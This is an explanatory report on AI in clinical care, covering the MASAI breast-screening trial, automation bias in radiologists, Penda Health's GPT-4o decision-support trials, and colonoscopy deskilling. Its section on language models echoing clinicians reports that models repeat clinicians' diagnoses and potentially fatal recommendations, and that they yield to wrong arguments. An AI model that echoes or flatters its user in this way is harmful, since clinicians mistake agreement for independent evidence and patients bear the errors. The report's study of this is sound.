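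If the software signs off X-rays alone, there are no human reports to compare with its results, so the hospital would have to ask radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If the software had missed an important finding in one in 1,000 of these, radiologists would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The hospital could also check cleared X-rays against later cancer diagnoses. This would take less of the radiologists' time but would reveal each mistake only after the patient's diagnosis had been delayed.

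## AI in breast screening

Breast screening programmes in much of Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so software can take over many of the second readings while a radiologist still looks at every image. A chest X-ray usually has only one reader, so software that replaces that person leaves nobody to catch its mistakes. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this approach to breast screening on more than 100,000 women.

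### Double reading and the risk score

In double reading, two radiologists examine the same mammogram independently, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting. The second radiologist may notice a cancer that the first overlooked. But Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the work of reading images, nearly all of which are negative.

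An AI risk score can show where a second reading is most likely to help. If 80% of cancers are in the tenth of mammograms that the software rates riskiest, a mammogram in that tenth is 36 times as likely to show cancer as one of the others. In that case, a programme with few radiologists should use its second readings on that tenth.

MASAI used a program called Transpara, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened next:

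| AI score | Radiologists who read it | Suspicious areas marked? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No |
| 8–9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |
| Riskiest 1% | Two, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm | Yes |

The radiologists could see the score from the start. The marks stayed hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

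Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Each woman was assigned after her mammogram, and neither she nor the staff who took the images knew her group. The radiologists did know, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. The same 16 radiologists therefore read mammograms from both groups, and those who preferred AI could not choose to read with it.

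| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

In one trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and did 44% fewer readings. The AI group had 83 more recalls, with 76 more cancers and only seven more false alarms. The trial counted readings rather than hours. Working time probably fell by less than 44%, because most of the readings removed were of low-risk mammograms, which tend to be quick to read.

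Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women the software ranked in the riskiest 1%, overruling it in about 400 cases.

### Why cancers between screenings matter more

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment that she didn't need. A program that found many harmless cancers would score very well if judged by the number of cancers it detected.

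An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. It has usually caused symptoms and tends to be more aggressive than a cancer found at screening. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should appear between screenings. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but the trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

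The interval cancer rate was the trial's primary outcome. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' aim of showing that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI. At the upper end of the interval, AI-supported screening would lead to about one more interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

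The trial therefore shows that a programme can cut its readings by nearly half without a large rise in interval cancers. It doesn't show that the rate fell, although the Lancet's press text, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12% reduction as established. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that Gommers and colleagues acknowledged the trial was too small to demonstrate superiority. A trial with a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction would need more than a million women.

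### How many of the extra cancers were harmless?

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so every harmless cancer that radiologists find raises it.

Because the computer assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. But from screening to the end of the two-year follow-up, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard-reading group, according to ecancer. Chance may account for some of the 65 extra cancers (a rough 95% interval is 10 to 120). Without AI, the rest would have been found later or not at all. If all 65 were harmless, the AI group's sensitivity for the remaining cancers would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, only three percentage points higher than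 with standard reading.

The types of cancer give some indication. Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and its low-grade form is the most likely to be harmless. Hernström and colleagues give the numbers found at screening:

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, low grade | 3 | 3 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 |
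| Ductal carcinoma in situ, high grade | 32 | 20 |
| Invasive cancer, grade I | 100 | 67 |
| Invasive cancer, grade II | 128 | 118 |
| Invasive cancer, grade III | 35 | 29 |

The number of low-grade in situ cancers detected didn't increase, which is reassuring because some of these may be harmless. Detected triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, rose from 6 to 16. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, and some of these may have been harmless too.

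An expert panel was more confident, arguing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, since a harmless cancer would usually also be small and confined to the breast.

Large tumours are a better guide, because few of them are harmless. There were 82 tumours over 20 millimetres with AI and 96 without, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. The lower number with AI is encouraging, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

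The next screening round should help show whether AI mainly brought diagnoses forward or found harmless cancers. If it mainly brought diagnoses forward, and both groups then have the same kind of screening, radiologists should find more cancers in the women who didn't have AI the first time. If that group's total never catches up, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

### Advice or a better use of readers?

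MASAI removed most second readings and, at the same time, gave radiologists a risk score, marks on suspicious areas and an instruction to recall most women in the top 1% of risk scores. The reduction in readings clearly came from removing second readings, since radiologists who saw the marks but still read every mammogram twice would have done just as many.

The AI's advice probably led to most of the extra cancer detections, since removing a second reader can't by itself reveal a cancer that two readers would have missed. In the Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss, researchers used old examinations to estimate the effect of allocation alone, with the AI's score deciding which ones a radiologist read. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, but the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had found at screening.

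Cancer detection has also risen when AI advised radiologists without changing how readings were allocated. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, studied a Spanish programme that kept double reading and gave its radiologists AI support. Hernström and colleagues report that detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. The study compared these women with similar women from an earlier period, so other changes in the programme could explain part of the increase.

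The gain in MASAI can't be divided exactly among its causes because the score both advised radiologists and guided how they allocated their attention. A radiologist who sees a 10 knows that cancer is fairly likely and may search for longer than one who sees a 2. The researchers intended this, hoping for a "beneficial bias" in which readers would miss fewer cancers among high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk ones.

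Separating the effect of AI allocation from that of AI advice would take four groups of women: one with standard double reading, one with double reading and AI advice, one with AI allocation but with the scores and marks hidden, and one with the full MASAI procedure. The MASAI trial had only the first and last of these groups.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The suggestions were then wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. A review mentioned earlier warned against applying this experiment directly to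 practice.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right, but experienced radiologists were somewhat more accurate when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which tends to cause unnecessary tests.

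These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, nobody read the images without AI. Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment had the same limitation. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

A newer experiment did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced NHS screening readers to judge 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The lack of a mark from the software seems to have reassured them, much as a withheld prediction can.

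The readers did better with AI on 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. The software displayed every mark with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, and readers may have done better because they took a low score as a sign that the area was harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal case with two marks that scored 35 and a third that scored 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this case without AI, compared with two with it.

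### How both results can be true

A laboratory experiment can measure the harm a wrong suggestion does, while a trial measures the balance of harm and benefit across all the women screened. Suppose that readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers that software misses, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. If the software misses 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset this loss. In the experiment's test set, the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the gain on the other 26 would have to be 17 points.

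Radiologists in MASAI looked at the image before they turned on the AI's marks, which also gave them some protection against wrong AI advice, though it may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists followed wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct first impression in 34% when they saw it second. Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, but they did not have this effect in the *JAMA* study of respiratory failure.

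AI screening can produce good overall results and still harm women whose cancers the software scores low. In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read these women's mammograms, and that radiologist had seen the reassuring score. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI and 40 without it. The difference may well be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no sign that lobular cancers get lower scores.

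The balance could also change as radiologists get used to the software. Detection rose by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more. More trust would help radiologists detect the cancers the AI marks, but it could make them less careful in looking for the ones it misses.

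### Telling readers when to trust the AI

After the 2023 experiment, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the software was, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a system of this kind at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026. It sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, gives these results:

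| | No AI | Standard AI | Uncertainty-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Chance that a cleared woman is free of cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%.) The apparently large improvement came from a test very unlike ordinary screening, as the second row shows. Without AI, a third of the women whom readers cleared had cancer, so cancers must have made up a large share of the cases, perhaps half. In a real programme, about six women in 1,000 have a cancer to find, so well over 99% of cleared women are free of it whether or not radiologists use AI.

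Specificity and AUROC did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that they stayed the same, especially as the article doesn't give the number of readers or cases. Sensitivity may have risen partly because readers became more willing to call a mammogram suspicious. Among 1,000 women screened, a rise in sensitivity from 61.7% to 95% would mean about two more cancers found, while a drop in specificity of three percentage points would mean about 30 more false alarms.

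The figures also don't show what readers did when the system labelled a wrong prediction as reliable. Those cases are the most important test of whether the system reduces automation bias, because the label might make the mistake more convincing. The figures don't show how many cases fell into the uncertain zone, or how well readers did on them, either. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for tests in more varied screening populations.

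A programme could assign readers to examinations based on the software's confidence. Dutch researchers applied such a strategy to more than 40,000 past examinations and estimated that it would cut radiologists' workload by 38% with no change in recalls or cancers found, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

### Other countries and other products

MASAI took place at four sites in southwest Sweden and used one make of mammography machine. All but two of its radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, and the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. Swedish radiologists also recall few women (1.9% without AI in MASAI, compared with 6.2% in the Spanish programme), so the nearly unchanged number of false positives may not hold in countries where radiologists recall more women.

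In the United States and South Korea, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. Applying MASAI's rule there would add about 7% to the number of readings. The AI's advice might still help radiologists in these countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a Korean study, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls.

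American experience is a reason for caution. US clinics widely adopted an older generation of software, computer-aided detection, and insurers paid for it. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit, as the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection also rose with AI in other European programmes, from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or their radiologists could explain some of the gain.

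The way a programme uses the software also matters. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and found about 4% more cancers, compared with 29% more in MASAI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with AI-STREAM but advises against using the pooled result, because the three studies addressed different questions. A much larger British trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is now testing AI as a replacement for the second reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

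A programme that buys Transpara may not get version 1.7.0, which MASAI tested. Hall (2025) describes a study of version 2.1.0 in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. Their AUROC was 4% higher with AI, but their sensitivity and specificity did not change. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns that even experienced readers who are used to good software may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the software perform worse. In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), she recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of mammograms that represents its patients.

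## Language-model assistants that advise, and that echo

A mammography program gives the same image the same score every time, so a hospital can test each new version on a fixed set of images. Language models are harder to test because their answers depend on how the clinician describes the patient, what she leaves out and whether she mentions what she already suspects. Answers can also vary for the same input. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors who entered the same written case sometimes got different diagnoses back. A language model may also change its answer if the clinician argues with it, which can't happen with a mammography score.

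### AI Consult at Penda Health

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for clinicians' mistakes while the patient is still at the clinic. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship, see most of the clinics' patients.

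Whenever the officer finishes typing in a key field of the record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the system automatically sends everything written so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can then leave her decision as it was. In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to run the check, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

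One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her when she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that Njeri says she would otherwise have missed.

For the study, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The final groups were 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. The software ran silently for the group without access, so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have seen. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

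The tool made little difference in the first month, when between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The main results come from these last seven weeks.

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians grade the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits from the whole study. The physicians didn't know that an AI tool was involved.

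| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

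Patients whose officers had the tool did not clearly do better. Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Among those reached, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports are also a doubtful measure of good treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

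OpenAI funded the study, chose the physician graders and took part in the analysis.

### What weak agreement between the graders means

Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the visits. Their kappa was 0.26 for errors in the history, 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. With diagnostic errors in about 32% of visits, a kappa of 0.23 implies that when one physician saw an error, a second would have seen one about 48% of the time, compared with 32% by chance. As with EEGs, the experts who supply the reference standard disagree about what is correct.

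The weak agreement between graders doesn't account for the result. They didn't know which officers had the tool, so their random mistakes would have made a real difference between the groups look smaller. If graders made their mistakes independently, the true gap in diagnostic errors could be about twice the measured one. The weak agreement casts more doubt on the absolute numbers. Korom and colleagues project 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors a year at Penda, but this figure relies on the judgment of a single grader, and a second grader would dispute about half of those errors.

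Mistakes that the graders shared would be a bigger problem, since adding more graders wouldn't remove them. The physician graders saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who examined a child's chest properly but didn't write it down would look worse than a colleague whom the software had reminded to record it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, especially for history-taking.

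The researchers also had two OpenAI models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% from the physicians' grades. Officers with AI Consult had been revising their notes until one OpenAI model stopped flagging problems, so another may have graded the notes well simply because it applies similar criteria. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility.

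### The randomised trial that followed

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult again at Penda, this time with patient outcomes as the main measure. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

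Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The uneven spread of the two groups across clinics may explain this reversal. At Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more would fit the data. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and an effect that large now looks unlikely.

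Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records and again preferred those written with AI Consult. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports better decisions in its title, but the reviewers had again judged records. The researchers found no improvement when they counted particular decisions, such as the correct use of antibiotics for fever or new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

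The reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red-alert messages at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers fully followed only 20% of the messages, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The trial had no programme of coaching and comparison like the one in 2025, which may be why its officers made less use of the advice. A health service that buys the software without the coaching would probably get results closer to the trial's.

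*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier review covering July to September 2024, before the current version of the software. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared in the officer's final notes. In 118 cases, the software's advice fully removed a risk in the officer's original notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit that size would find none only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two sets of reviewers were probably applying different standards.

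### Who should give the first opinion?

AI Consult reads the officer's diagnosis before commenting on it. Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI assesses a case first. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors either to see the AI's assessment of a written case before giving their own, or to give their own first and then paste it into the AI along with the case. They used a custom prompt to instruct the AI (a version of GPT-4) to analyse the case independently, then compare the two assessments and criticise both. Graders marked the answers out of 19, with points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

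| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The "without AI" score comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second. Their rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any benefit of looking at the case again. The AI-first group's 10-point advantage is better evidence of the AI's effect, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups of doctors.

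The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Both orders reduced the number of very low scores, so AI may have helped most on the cases that doctors handled worst. But in the group that saw the AI second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after doctors read its advice.

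These gains contrast with an earlier trial that used the same cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors ordinary access to GPT-4. Doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without, while the model alone scored much higher. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative prompt for the better results in the later trial. Greater experience with AI is another possible explanation, since 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Neither trial found that doctors with AI outperformed the AI alone, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes the same of a 2025 trial on decisions about patients' care.

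The order also affected the AI, although it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers when producing its own independent list. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers.

### Echoing the clinician

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this effect in 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each model a case by itself, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended some harmful next steps. They ran every combination 20 times and told the models to do their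 own analysis.

After a model was shown the expert's reasoning, the share of its answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%. For next steps, the share rose from 20% to 54%. When the researchers reran cases from the order trial with GPT-4o and the doctors' real answers, the share with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8% to 79%.

A model can appear more accurate by echoing an expert. When the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20 percentage points more often on average, but they could have copied it. With the misleading reasoning, they included the correct diagnosis 5 points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

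The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the misleading recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal to a patient, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, but its prompt instructs it to look for errors and defines what counts as serious, so it may echo officers less.

### Why an echo is not a second opinion

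Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of a certain kind of case, and asks an assistant for a second opinion. An independent assistant names the same diagnosis 80% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong. An assistant that has read her reasoning agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 85% when she is wrong. If the assistant agrees, the chance that she is right is:

- Independent: (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 95%
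- Echoing: (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 72%

The echoing assistant agrees with her more often, but its agreement adds almost nothing to the 70% she started with. When they agree with her, both assistants give her own diagnosis with reasons, so she can't tell from the screen which one she is using. If she treats the echo as independent evidence, she will be far too confident.

Lopez and colleagues also measured something close to these rates by having a simulated clinician argue with the models. When the clinician argued for a different diagnosis, GPT-4o switched from a wrong one to the right one every time, and from the right one to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. Persuading GPT-4o is therefore almost no evidence of being right (a likelihood ratio of 1.03). The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering accepted about 27% of correct arguments and 6% of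 wrong ones, a ratio of about 4. Persuading them is stronger evidence of being right, but they also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments.

Echoing could also affect consistency between doctors. A fixed score is the same for every doctor who sees the same patient, so their judgments tend to converge if they move towards it. An assistant that echoes could give two doctors who disagree different answers, each supporting the doctor who asked. They would disagree as much as before and probably be more confident. As far as I can tell, nobody has measured this directly, though a study would only need several doctors to enter their own views of the same cases.

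### Ways to get an independent answer

The simplest remedy is to ask the model before telling it what the clinician thinks. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that tend to conform, and the order trial suggests that it doesn't reduce accuracy. But a doctor who reads the AI's answer first may be influenced by it, as happened to the radiologists who saw wrong advice first. She could avoid both problems by writing down her own view, giving the model only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two. Some doctors in the order trial did roughly this, against their instructions, when they pasted in the case without their own assessment.

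Even then, the model's answer wouldn't be completely independent of the clinician outside an experiment. In these trials, somebody else had written up the case. On a ward, the clinician decides what to ask, which tests to order and what to record, often with a diagnosis already in mind. If she suspects a stomach ulcer and never asks whether the pain gets worse with exercise, a model that reads her notes is unlikely to suggest heart disease.

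Another approach is to tell the model that the clinician might be wrong. Lopez and colleagues tried this with three models by adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input, by describing the clinician as inexperienced in the model's instructions, or by doing both. Misleading reasoning had reduced how often GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three methods eliminated this drop while keeping the benefit of expert reasoning. They also made the models much less likely to repeat mildly or moderately harmful advice in most of their runs. However, they didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations, and one method made it repeat them more often.

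A hospital could also run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. On average across the 21 versions, this reduced the share of potentially fatal recommendations that the model repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones. It worked less well for GPT-4o, where the share fell from 78% to 30%. Voting removes mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, which are the noise in the earlier arithmetic, but it doesn't remove bias. GPT-4o made its remaining mistakes in most of its runs, so they passed the vote.

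Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made it more resistant to misleading input but also harder to correct. The share of correct arguments it accepted fell from 86% to 26%. A hospital that wants a second opinion might accept this, but a doctor who has noticed something the model missed would find it frustrating.

### Large gains, and planted errors

Newer randomised experiments found much larger benefits on written cases than the 2024 trial did. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial with 60 doctors, those with a language model scored 71% and those without one scored 43%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, published in 2026, students with a model listed the correct diagnosis among their top five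 91% of the time, compared with 47% for students without one. The students with a model took longer over each case (505 seconds against 287), and their confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.

Averages like these include some cases in which the advice made a doctor's answer worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the study in which citations made wrong answers more convincing, found that overall accuracy on skin disease questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answers, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The study wasn't randomised, but the model had not seen the doctors' answers, so it could not have been echoing them when it agreed. On the 192 questions that three doctors each rated, the model was right about 88% of the time, so the doctors would probably have scored higher if they had always copied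 it.

*When AI steers clinicians wrong*, a 2026 summary by NEJM Clinician, describes the most direct test of bad advice. In the trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, and those who received the flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores. This was the same kind of automation bias that fixed classifiers produce, and it occurred even though the doctors had trained to use AI and were free to ignore it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference arose because bad advice lowered scores and how much because good advice raised them.

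Experience may give doctors some protection from a model's influence, or at least leave them less to gain from its help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

The 2026 trials show that doctors with a language model now clearly do better on written cases than doctors without one. They don't yet show a clear benefit for patients, because the Kenyan trial, the strongest of them, found no clear reduction in treatment failures. The Kenyan, order and planted-error trials all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models. A better model would give bad advice less often, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that it might also echo less. To find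 out whether doctors would be any better at recognising its remaining mistakes, a trial would have to plant errors in a current model's advice.

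## Doctors' skills and legal position when they rely on AI

To check an AI's advice, a doctor has to be able to make the diagnosis herself and feel free to disagree. Regular use of AI could weaken her skills, and fear of a malpractice suit could discourage her from overruling it. The best-known evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. The evidence on lawsuits comes mainly from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

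### Polyp detection before and after AI

Colonoscopy software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. A common measure of a doctor's skill is her adenoma detection rate, the share of her examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so their doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the software arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations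 after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed, at about six per 100 examinations.

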